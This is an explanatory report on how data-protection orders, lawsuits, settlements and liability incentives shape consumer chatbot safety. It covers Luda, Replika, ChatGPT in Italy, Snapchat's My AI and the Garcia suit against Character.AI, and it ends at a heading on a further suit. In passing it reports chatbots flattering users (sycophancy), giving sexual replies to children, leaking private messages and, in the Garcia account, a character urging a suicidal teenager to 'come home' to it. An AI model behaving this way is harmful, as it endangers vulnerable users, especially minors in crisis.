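# How government enforcement and lawsuits change the safety practices of consumer AI chatbot companies

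## How legal pressure can reach a chatbot's design

A consumer chatbot is an AI system that a company offers to the public for open-ended conversation, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta AI or xAI's Grok. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are consumer chatbots that act as a friend, partner or character over many conversations. The distinction between companion chatbots and other consumer chatbots is blurry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, wrote in 2025 that chatbots in general tend to communicate "like a friend or confidant", and that children and teenagers in particular may come to trust and form relationships with them.

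Since 2021, data-protection authorities, consumer-protection officials, US state attorneys general and bereaved families have pressed chatbot companies to change how their products treat users, especially children and people in crisis. The first orders came from South Korea and Italy. By late 2026, several US states were suing OpenAI. To judge what this pressure has achieved, readers need to know which parts of a chatbot a company can change, what each legal instrument can require, and why a company might change its product without a court order.

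### What a company can change

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue a conversation plausibly. Its maker then trains it further on examples and ratings of good replies. This later training sets much of the chatbot's manner, and it can produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong or in danger. Retraining is slow, but it affects every reply. The chatbot company also writes system instructions on how the model should behave, which it places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It can rewrite these in an afternoon, but the model may not follow them reliably.

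Other safeguards (features, rules or training choices meant to reduce harm to users) operate outside the model. Crisis-detection software scans messages for signs of suicidal thoughts or planned violence, and can show a helpline number, stop the conversation or switch it to a more cautious model. Staff can review flagged conversations and decide whether to alert someone outside the company.

A company can also control who uses the chatbot and for how long. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age, including identity documents, face scans and age prediction, which estimates from behaviour whether the user is a minor. Parental controls let a parent link to a child's account and restrict it. Session limits interrupt or end long conversations. A company can go further by barring minors from open-ended chat or withdrawing a model it judges unsafe.

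These measures vary greatly in cost to the company. A helpline message is nearly free, while a time limit or a ban on minors reduces the use from which the company hopes to earn money. All of them are easier to make than changes to a car or a toaster, because the company runs the chatbot on its own servers and can change it for every user at once.

### The instruments

| Instrument | Who can use it | What they must show | What it can compel |
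|---|---|---|---|
| Information demand | The FTC, through a 6(b) order; attorneys general and parties to a lawsuit, through a subpoena | That the questions bear on a lawful inquiry; no breach of law | Documents, written answers, testimony |
| Data-protection order | A national data-protection authority | Unlawful handling of personal data | Limits on data use or a halt to it, corrections, fines |
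| Consumer-protection suit | The FTC or a state attorney general | An unfair or deceptive business practice | Penalties, refunds, an injunction |
| Product-liability suit | An injured user or a bereaved family | A defect in design or warnings that caused the injury | Damages; seldom a design change directly |
| Injunction | A court, at the request of a party | Usually a legal wrong, or a likely one, that money alone would not repair | Specific acts, with penalties for disobedience |
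| Settlement | The parties, by agreement | Nothing | Whatever they agree, including product features |

An information demand only requires a company to answer questions. In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders, which it uses for studies and which do not accuse the recipients of wrongdoing, to Alphabet, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The companies had 45 days to reply, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. The FTC asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and how they enforce their own age limits. A company that has never tested for a particular harm has to say so in writing, which gives it at least some reason to start testing. A subpoena can cover the same material, but it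 is part of an investigation or a lawsuit, so an accusation may follow.

Data-protection authorities can act faster than the courts. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a national authority can order a company to stop processing personal data without first going to court, though the company may appeal afterwards. It can also fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because a chatbot has to process what people type into it, an order to stop processing can close the service in a whole country. However, the authority must find a breach of data law, and a company whose chatbot flatters a suicidal user may not have committed one.

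Consumer-protection law fits that kind of harm better. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A US state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can bring such a case without proving that the chatbot caused any particular death. Proving that the company misleadingly claimed its product was safe for teenagers may be enough.

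A family suing under product liability has the harder task. It must show that the chatbot's design was defective or that the company gave no reasonable warning of its risks. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes a design as defective, in essence, if the maker could have used a safer alternative that was not excessively costly. For a chatbot, the alternative might be the same product with a working crisis cut-off. The family must also prove that the defect caused the injury, which the company can contest by pointing to illness, other events in the person's life or the person's own decision. If the family wins, the court orders the company to pay, but the verdict does not normally specify which safeguard the company should build.

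Legal pressure can reach a chatbot's design through a settlement that specifies product changes. According to AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), Meta agreed in August 2026 to settle claims by 47 states over Facebook and Instagram. The proposed terms would impose a hard cap on children's daily use, ban push notifications during school hours on weekdays, and require age assurance, stronger parental controls, limits on "like" counts, and content controls against material about eating disorders and self-harm. The case concerned social media, but several of these terms would transfer to a chatbot with little rewording.

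### Two American defences

Section 230, a provision of a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. It protects Facebook when a user posts something libelous, and a chatbot company can argue that it also covers replies a model assembles from other people's text.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and a court's award of damages counts as government action. A company that invokes the amendment argues that its chatbot's replies are protected speech and that a court therefore may not punish the company for their content.

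Whether Section 230 covers generated text is an open question, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) gives the obvious argument against coverage, which is that ChatGPT itself provides the information. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarises the opposing view of a scholar, Arias, that a generative platform cannot count as a speaker because all its content comes from third parties. She wants policymakers to settle the matter before courts do so abruptly. A federal court in California has so far avoided a fixed rule. In two cases about Meta's use of generative AI to enhance or revise content, chiefly advertising, the court treated whether Meta had contributed enough to lose protection as a question of fact, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not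 the Posts*.

Judges generally leave disputed facts until after discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant internal documents and answer questions. A defence that cannot end a case early therefore does not protect a company from having to disclose its files. Plaintiffs also try to avoid both defences by challenging the chatbot's design, such as the lack of an age check or crisis cut-off, rather than its words. In 2025, a federal judge accepted part of that approach in *Garcia*, the first wrongful-death suit against Character.AI. Neither defence binds regulators in Italy or South Korea.

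### From pressure to product change

Legal pressure changes a chatbot's design most directly through a binding order or settlement that requires a specific change and penalizes the company for refusing. The company can still comply in one country only, add a weak version of the feature that meets the wording of the requirement, or leave the market.

The prospect of liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm even without any order. The $17 billion Meta settlement, equal to about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue, gave chatbot companies an indication of how large that liability could be. AP reported that Meta had put the possible penalties in the case as high as $1.4 trillion, though legal experts called that sum unlikely if not impossible. When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World,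 presented the suits as a follow-up to the Meta case and raised the prospect of bankruptcy.

Discovery puts a different kind of pressure on companies. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, argue that it sometimes takes a lawsuit to uncover the newsworthy story behind a dangerous product, and that the news then draws in consumers and regulators. A company may change a product, or settle, to keep that story from coming out. The Meta trial was a week old when the settlement ended it. The head of Instagram had begun to testify, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not yet appeared. A settlement can therefore win safeguards for users while keeping evidence from the public.

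Legal pressure reaches a company through its investors most visibly when it prepares to sell shares, because US securities law requires it to disclose material risks. The 335-page filing of Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had 93 pages of risk factors (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They included the chance that inadequate safety measures would lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". In June 2026, days after filing papers for a share offering, OpenAI received a subpoena from several states about user safety (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, put the coalition at 42 attorneys general. An unresolved investigation makes shares harder to price. A company can reduce that uncertainty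 by settling or by showing investors new safeguards, but it can also just disclose the risk and carry on.

Insurance could strengthen or weaken a company's financial reason to make its chatbot safer, though so far this rests more on reasoning than on documented cases. If a policy pays the damages, the company bears less of the cost, unless the insurer charges more for a riskier product or insists on safeguards. If the insurer refuses cover, the company bears the whole cost. Refusing became easier in January 2026, when the body that drafts standard US policy forms introduced optional exclusions for injury "arising out of" generative AI. One of the forms removes cover for bodily injury, the category into which a death or self-harm claim would normally fall. Insurers might want the exclusions because one faulty system can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and because there is little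 loss history from which to set a price (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). A lawyer told Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, that more insurers were filing to use the exclusions but were still deciding how broad to make them. Anthropic warned in its share filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

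Finally, a company may act to forestall a law or influence its wording. Lennett's *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* notes that in the week of the FTC's 6(b) orders, California's State Assembly passed SB 243, a bill requiring safeguards around chatbot conversations and giving families a right to sue. A company that already has parental controls can tell legislators that a mandate is unnecessary or should match what it has built. It has less reason to act if it expects the federal government to block state laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, the White House's 2026 framework calls for a single national AI standard that would override state laws, and recommends that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models".

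### When a safeguard pays

Economists treat the effect of liability as a problem of cost. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the number of harms it should expect at that level of care, *q* the chance that a harm leads to a payment, and *L* the size of the payment. The company chooses *x* to make this sum as small as possible:

x + q · p(x) · L

More care raises the first term and lowers the second. The company does best by spending on care until one more dollar reduces expected payments by one dollar, which happens when −q · p′(x) · L = 1. For society, the sum to minimize is x + p(x) · H, where *H* is the full harm in each case. If q · L is smaller than H, the company will tend to spend too little.

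Whether a safeguard saves a company money can depend on *q*, the likelihood that somebody can make the company pay for a harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safeguard costs $20 million and prevents five harms, each of which would cost the company $10 million if it had to pay. At *q* = 0.1, the safeguard saves an expected $5 million (0.1 × 5 × $10 million), which is less than it costs. At *q* = 0.6, the same safeguard saves an expected $30 million, which is more than it costs. The break-even point is *q* = 0.4.

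The cost *x* should also include lost engagement. If the same safeguard drives away $12 million of business because users chat less or leave for a rival, its total cost is $32 million and it no longer pays for itself, even at q = 0.6. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, made a similar point at the states' trial, testifying that when people step away from the product, "they are not going to make any money". By this reasoning, companies under pressure would readily add helpline messages but put off time limits and bans on minors.

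Each legal detail above affects a term in the formula. Section 230 and the First Amendment lower *q* where courts accept them, and discovery raises it by giving plaintiffs proof. An insurance exclusion raises the company's share of *L*. A state's civil penalties add a cost that does not depend on a family proving what caused a death. Bankruptcy limits what a company can pay to what it owns, so a young company with few assets may have little more to lose from ten deaths than from one.

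### Does liability make products safer?

Evidence from older products does not clearly support the formula's prediction that liability improves safety. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability gives companies an incentive to make products safer, but conclude that for widely sold products it probably adds little to the pressure from worried customers and safety regulators. Liability costs for makers of small aircraft rose about ninefold between 1976 and 1986, yet fatal accidents did not fall any faster. Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in the late 1970s to 217 a year in the mid-1980s, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same. Each dollar that reached a victim also cost more than a dollar in legal expenses. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, a review published by the Cato Institute, warns that courts may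 judge unfamiliar risks more harshly than familiar ones, and so discourage new products that are safer overall.

Goldberg and Zipursky reply that this is scant evidence for abolishing a body of law. Two earlier reviews of the same studies had reached no firm conclusion. Aircraft and vaccines are unusual test cases, because buyers already want planes that don't crash and biology limits how far anyone can redesign a vaccine. Markets also react slowly. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people before the recall. Goldberg and Zipursky cite interviews from 1983 in which executives of large firms gave liability more weight in design decisions than regulation or reputation, although the same interviews showed that the courts often gave firms no clear guidance.

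Both sides draw on the same study of cars, by John Graham. In statistics for 1950 to 1988, he found no detectable effect of liability on road deaths. He also did five case studies, of Ford Pinto fuel tanks and other hazards. Liability was never necessary for the improvement in these cases, a finding that Polinsky and Shavell stress. Goldberg and Zipursky stress that it contributed in most of them and seemed to bring the change sooner in some. The two sides' disagreement is largely about who has the burden of proof when the data are this poor.

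The sceptical case applies less well to chatbots than to cars. Polinsky and Shavell think liability is most useful where customers cannot see a danger and regulators have not dealt with it. A chatbot's worst failures happen in private conversations that parents and other customers never read, and most places had no safety rules for chatbots when the first suits were filed. Polinsky and Shavell also find a stronger case for liability to strangers, who cannot punish a company by taking their business elsewhere. This is relevant to people whom a chatbot user attacks. But they point out that a court may know as little as the market did about which precautions are useful. The benefit that Graham did find, earlier fixes, is also worth more for chatbots, because a company can change its chatbot for everyone in a day.

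### Telling whether pressure caused a change

Graham classified his cases by whether liability was a necessary, sufficient, contributing or insignificant cause of each improvement. The same categories work for changes to chatbots, and four kinds of evidence help show which category a change belongs in.

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect and also the easiest to misread. A safeguard that appears a week after a lawsuit may have been in development for months, with the suit affecting only when the company announced it. A company may also add a safeguard before any lawsuit because it expects one. In Instagram's case, for example, newspapers reported in 2021 that Meta knew of harm to teenage girls, states sued in 2023, and the settlement came in 2026. During that period, Meta introduced separate accounts for teenagers. It is impossible to tell from the dates alone whether the press, the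 states or Meta's own plans led to those accounts.

A company's stated reason for adding a safeguard is stronger evidence when it goes against the company's interest. Companies like to present safeguards as their own initiative and seldom credit a plaintiff, partly because they fear seeming to admit fault, although US federal evidence rules generally bar plaintiffs from using a later improvement to prove an earlier defect. So when a company says it added a feature because a regulator required it, that is good evidence that the requirement led to the change, but when a company doesn't mention a lawsuit, we can infer little about whether the lawsuit had an effect.

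Internal documents are the best evidence that legal pressure changed a chatbot's design, but they are also the scarcest. If a memo shows that a company rejected a safeguard because it would reduce use, and the company then adopted that safeguard after a complaint, the sequence comes close to proof. Such documents usually become public only through discovery, a trial or a whistleblower, and the case may settle before that happens.

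Comparing a sued company with companies not under pressure helps avoid crediting the lawsuit with a change the whole industry was making anyway. If a rival that nobody had sued made the same change in the same month, a shared cause such as new technology or a coming law becomes more likely. But it is hard to find a rival that the pressure has not affected. The FTC sent orders to seven companies on one day, and any company's lawyers can read a complaint against a competitor, so two companies that make the same change at the same time may both be responding to a suit that names only one of them.

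## Data-protection orders against Luda, Replika, ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI, 2021 to 2025

Regulators first used privacy law to act against chatbots. In 2021 hardly any country had rules on how a chatbot should treat a child or a lonely adult, but many had a data-protection authority that could ask what a company did with the personal data people typed in. These authorities could act without proving that a chatbot had hurt anyone. South Korea's acted against the companion chatbot Luda, Italy's against Replika and ChatGPT, and the United Kingdom's against My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat.

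### Luda in South Korea

Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, released Luda (also written Iruda) in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company withdrew the chatbot about three weeks later. Users had elicited hostile remarks about lesbians and disabled people from it, and some suspected that its replies contained strangers' private messages.

People had given two other Scatter Lab apps, Textat and Science of Love, access to their conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. The company then used those conversations to develop and run Luda, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. It took 9.4 billion chats from some 600,000 people without their consent, according to *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data* (Lee, 2021).

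On 28 April 2021, about 100 days after opening its investigation, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found eight violations of the country's privacy law. It fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $93,000, and issued corrective orders. This was the first time the commission had punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*.

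Scatter Lab had already taken Luda offline under public criticism before the fine, but the fine probably affected how Luda returned. The old version picked its replies from a store of real people's messages. When the company relaunched the chatbot in October 2022, a new language model composed the replies, a change that closely fits the commission's findings. Scatter Lab also added software to catch abusive exchanges. The finding about consent did not call for this, so the outcry over the hostile remarks is a likelier reason.

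### Replika in Italy

In early 2023 journalists reported that Replika, run by the San Francisco company Luka, gave sexual replies to children. On 2 February the president of Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency power that let him act alone if the board ratified his decision within 30 days.

The *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), issued by the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, was based on two defects in Replika. The app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and it did not block people who then said they were under age. Its privacy policy also gave no clear legal basis for using their data. A contract could not be the legal basis for using children's data, because children cannot enter into such a contract under Italian law. The order required Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately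 and to report within 20 days on the steps it had taken. Luka blocked Italians from using the service.

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the block if Luka met six conditions. Luka had to show an updated privacy policy before registration, put an age gate on every sign-up page, and add a cooling-off period so that a child who was turned away could not simply enter another birth date. It also had to make it easy for users to see, correct or delete their data. The last two conditions required only plans, one for keeping out people under 18 and the other for letting users report inappropriate replies. Luka wrote in July that it had met all six.

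Almost two years later, the Garante tested the result and recorded its findings in *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). A child who had signed up with a false birth date could later enter the real one in the profile and keep access. A person could get around the 24-hour cooling-off period by browsing privately and giving a different email address. Luka had promised language analysis to spot minors, but the software asked users to confirm their age only when they said outright that they were under 18. Users could flag a bad reply, though the Garante could not find out what happened afterwards. The privacy policy now explained the legal basis for each use of data, but it existed only in English and did not say how long Luka kept the data.

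The fine was €5 million, according to the Garante's May 2025 press release *AI*. It was for how the service operated on the day of the 2023 order. The Garante separately gave Luka 30 days to fix the remaining faults, and also opened a new inquiry into how Luka had trained its model. Luka appealed, and the Garante's notice lists the appeal as pending.

Luka told the Garante that its mobile app had turned away minors even before the order, but the Garante concluded that the company had introduced age checks only afterwards. Without the order, Luka very probably would not have added an age gate, at least not then, but the order was not enough to make the gate work well.

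### Why Luka removed erotic role-play

In the first days of February 2023, Replika also stopped responding to sexual advances from users outside Italy. Erotic role-play had been part of a paid tier that cost about $70 a year. Vice reported that users noticed the change shortly after the Italian announcement of 3 February. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the removal as a response to the order.

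Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, told Reuters that neither the Italian ban nor investors had anything to do with the decision (Tong, 2023, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*). According to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*, she said that the filter had been in preparation long before the order and that Luka had thought about limiting romantic conversations as early as 2018.

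Some facts support the chief executive's statements, though she had an interest in making them. The order covered only Italy, and Luka complied by closing the service there, so it had no legal need to change the chatbot elsewhere. Users had already complained in January about uninvited sexual advances. Tong also reported that Character.AI, which Italy had not blocked, had recently removed pornographic content and soon afterwards raised more than $200 million. Character.AI replied that it had never supported such content. Many large investors avoid anything close to pornography, so both companies may have had the same commercial motive.

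Luka's letters to the regulator suggest the opposite. On 31 March 2023 it asked the Garante to lift the block and listed the changes it had made with reference to the order, including limiting sexual conversations to people who were active on 1 February. Luka had restored the feature for existing users on 24 March, after weeks of protest. The letter is good evidence but not decisive, since a company that wants a block lifted will present whatever it has changed as compliance.

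In Graham's terms, the order probably contributed to the removal. It may have sped up a change Luka was already considering, because other European authorities could have followed Italy and the possible fines were large for a small company. The available evidence does not show that Luka would have kept the feature without the order.

### Users' distress after the removal

The sudden removal gave De Freitas and colleagues a natural experiment, meaning an outside event that changes people's circumstances much as a researcher's intervention would. They collected all 12,793 archived posts, written by 3,784 users, from January and February 2023 in Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. They divided the posts at 3 February, and used software to sort them by sentiment and a word list to find expressions of mental-health trouble.

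| Measure | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with mental-health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts had not risen similarly in the same weeks of 2022, so the increase was not seasonal. There was also no similar rise after another Replika update in June 2023. The researchers read a random 100 of the posts that the software had classed as sad. Sixty tied the sadness to changes in the chatbot, and 40 described losing the companion altogether.

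The mental-health result is weaker than the fivefold rise in its share suggests, because the rise starts from four posts and people who post during an uproar may differ from those who post in a quiet month. News of the Italian order broke at the same time as the update, so the analysis cannot fully separate reactions to the two. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work is correlational. The data also do not show how many minors the change spared from sexual conversations.

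To test whether updates cause distress, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine one. Users rated their mourning at about 51 on a 100-point scale when the imagined companion turned cold, against 8 when it stayed the same. If the company also let them return to the old version, the rating for a cold companion fell to 39. Imagining a loss is a poor substitute for experiencing one, but the results support the view that the change itself caused distress. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) adds further support, citing an analysis of 30 disruptions on companion platforms in which expressions of anxiety, grief and suicidal feeling rose immediately afterwards.

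Abruptly removing a feature can harm the people regulators want to protect. Letting users return to the old version would reduce that harm, but a regulator can hardly allow this when the old version is the danger. Regulators could more easily require notice to users and a gradual change. The Italian order required neither, and it did not require Luka to remove the feature.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023, eight weeks after it blocked Replika, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It announced the order the next day. A fault on 20 March had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, did not inform the people whose data it collected, and did not check ages although its terms excluded children under 13. It also objected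 that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy.

On 11 April the Garante set conditions for ChatGPT's return, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used data for training. It had to let people object to that use, whether or not they had an account, and let them correct or delete false statements about themselves. It could no longer rely on a contract as its legal basis for training and had to choose consent or "legitimate interest", which weighs the company's purpose against people's rights. Returning users had to pass an age gate immediately, and OpenAI had to add a stronger age-verification system by the end of September. The Garante also wanted a public information campaign.

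ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block. OpenAI had added the notice and an objection form for Europeans. Returning Italians clicked a button to confirm that they were at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. New users entered a date of birth. OpenAI told the Garante that it could not yet correct false statements inside the model and offered deletion instead.

The link between pressure and change is clearer here than in the Replika case, because the changes matched a published list and the service returned once OpenAI had made them. Three days before the return, OpenAI also gave users worldwide a setting that kept their chats out of training, but the cause of that change is less certain. The Italian list did not require a worldwide setting, and we cannot tell from the dates alone whether OpenAI had planned it anyway.

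The Garante did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, when it announced a €15 million penalty for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform users, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025).

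The Court of Rome suspended the decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) reports that the annulment covered both the fine and the campaign. The court held that Italy had no right to judge the company, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, which dates the full reasoning to 28 May 2026. The ruling did not clear OpenAI of the alleged breaches.

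Under the General Data Protection Regulation's one-stop-shop rule, if a company has its main European establishment in one member state, that state's authority leads on cross-border cases. If it has no establishment in the EU, each national authority can act on its own territory. OpenAI had no EU establishment when Italy blocked ChatGPT, but it had one in Ireland by the time of the fine.

Luka had tried a similar defence, telling the Garante that the Dutch authority should take the case because Luka had staff in the Netherlands. The Garante rejected this because Luka had not named the Dutch company or supplied any documents, and its own terms described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. This may make Luka's appeal harder to win than OpenAI's.

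### Italian developers during the ChatGPT block

Economists could use the block as an experiment because it came suddenly and in only one country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed about 8,200 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. About 1,800 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. The paper used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the before-to-after change among the Austrian and French users from the change among the Italian users over the same days, to remove effects common to all three countries.

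The main measure was whether a developer published a release, a finished version of a program, on a given day. Developers who listed an employer or other organisation normally had about a 2.4% chance of doing so. That chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, or roughly half, on the first two working days of the block. Over the next three working days the difference was small and no longer statistically significant. Developers who listed no affiliation showed no clear change at any point.

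The abstract's claim that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% is broader than the result supports. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of activity in two groups of users, and only one of the eight comparisons was significant for the first two days. Total activity on the site did not fall detectably. Another paper on the same ban, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available. *Beyond Code* (2025), which compares Italian developers with French and Portuguese ones, warns that differences between countries' users can bias such estimates.

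The evidence on circumvention is more useful for judging the block as a safeguard. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Milan appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky gathered data from every EU country on Google searches for VPNs and on the use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. They then combined the data from the other countries to estimate how much people in Italy would have searched for VPNs and used Tor without the block.

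On the first working day, VPN searches in Italy were 52 percentage points above that estimate on Google's relative scale, and over the week they averaged 21 points above it. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to the network that are harder for firewalls to identify, rose by nearly 10%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

The study's explanation is that developers lost two days to finding a way around the block and then carried on as before. The timing fits, but the data don't show the same people searching for a VPN and returning to work. National search figures also don't include users' ages, so the study can't show whether the block kept children away from ChatGPT. It does suggest that a determined user could get past the block within days.

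### My AI in the United Kingdom

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection authority, investigated Snapchat's My AI but did not block it. Snap launched the chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all users on 19 April. The ICO opened its investigation in June and sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October, according to the ICO's *Other decisions* (2024). Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK, and My AI processed the data of users including children aged 13 to 17.

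The legal ground was the duty to write a data protection impact assessment before handling personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, rate the risks and set out what the company will do about them. Snap wrote its first version only three days before the launch. According to Anthony Collins' *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*, even the fourth version had only a brief table of risks and did not explain its ratings of their likelihood and severity. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) stressed the risks to children and said the findings were provisional. A final notice could have stopped Snap from processing data for My AI.

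Snap completed a fifth version on 22 November, 47 days after the notice. The ICO accepted it in its *Decision of the Information Commissioner*, dated 21 May 2024, and closed the case without a fine or any other enforcement action. Slaughter and May's *Insights from the ICO's Snap decision on GenAI enforcement* interprets the outcome as a regulator working with a company to reduce risk.

The notice very probably led to the better assessment, since four earlier versions had failed. It is much harder to tell whether it changed My AI's conversations with teenagers. An impact assessment can, in principle, change a chatbot's behaviour, because the company has to identify the risks and commit to measures against them. But the ICO was judging whether Snap had assessed the risks properly, and a chatbot can still answer a distressed teenager badly after a thorough assessment.

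### What fast orders changed and what they left alone

Data-protection authorities were good at getting changes that they could check by opening the product or reading a document, such as a clearer privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of one's data, or a date-of-birth box. These changes were real gains for users' rights, but they were cheap to make and, apart from the age gates, hardly reduced use of the chatbots. The age gates mostly relied on users to give their true age, and the companies were slow to build anything stronger.

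The orders had far less effect on how the models behaved in conversation. The Garante cited Replika's replies to children as one of its reasons for the block, but only one of its six conditions dealt with the content of replies, and that condition required only a plan for a reporting function. Privacy law applied to ChatGPT's answers only where they were false statements about identifiable people. None of the Italian conditions covered sycophancy, responses to suicidal users or conversation length.

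This follows from the law more than from timidity among the authorities, since a harmful reply does not necessarily breach data law. An authority could argue that a reply encouraging a user's despair breaches the duty of fairness or the duty to build in protection from the start. But it would then have to define a good reply, which is much harder than asking for an Italian translation of a privacy policy. It would also need to test the model over many conversations and retest it after every update.

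In both Italian cases, the threat of losing the market led the company to make changes within weeks, while the fines came about two years after the blocks. The Rome judgment limits the Garante's power to make that threat once a chatbot company has its main European establishment in another member state. The Garante can then normally act alone only in exceptional circumstances, with provisional measures that last no more than three months.

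## The first wrongful-death suit against Character.AI, 2024 to 2025

The data-protection orders had little effect on how chatbots talked to distressed teenagers. Product liability law could apply to those conversations, because a family can sue over any design defect that injures someone. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Orlando, Florida, brought the first wrongful-death suit against Character Technologies over its companion chatbot, Character.AI.

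### What Garcia alleged

Character.AI offers conversations with "Characters", which imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. Users can also create their own. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using the app in April 2023 and died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14.

*Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises her account. Sewell talked mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within months he became withdrawn and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and suspected social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and sent his last messages to a character he had written that he loved. The character replied by urging him to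 come home to it.

Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024) relied mainly on strict liability, which does not require proof that a company was negligent. She alleged that the app's design was defective, because it could have been made much safer for minors at little extra cost, and that the company had failed to warn children and parents of the dangers. She also alleged negligence and violations of Florida's law against deceptive and unfair business practices. Other claims concerned sexual messages to a minor, the company's profit from Sewell's data and subscription, and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

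Garcia also sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google, which declined to release their model in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI the next year. Google supplied computing power from 2023, and in August 2024 it made a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model and rehire both men. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google emphasised it was a separate company from Character.AI. Having Google as a defendant raised the amount Garcia could hope to collect.

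### The Texas families' suit

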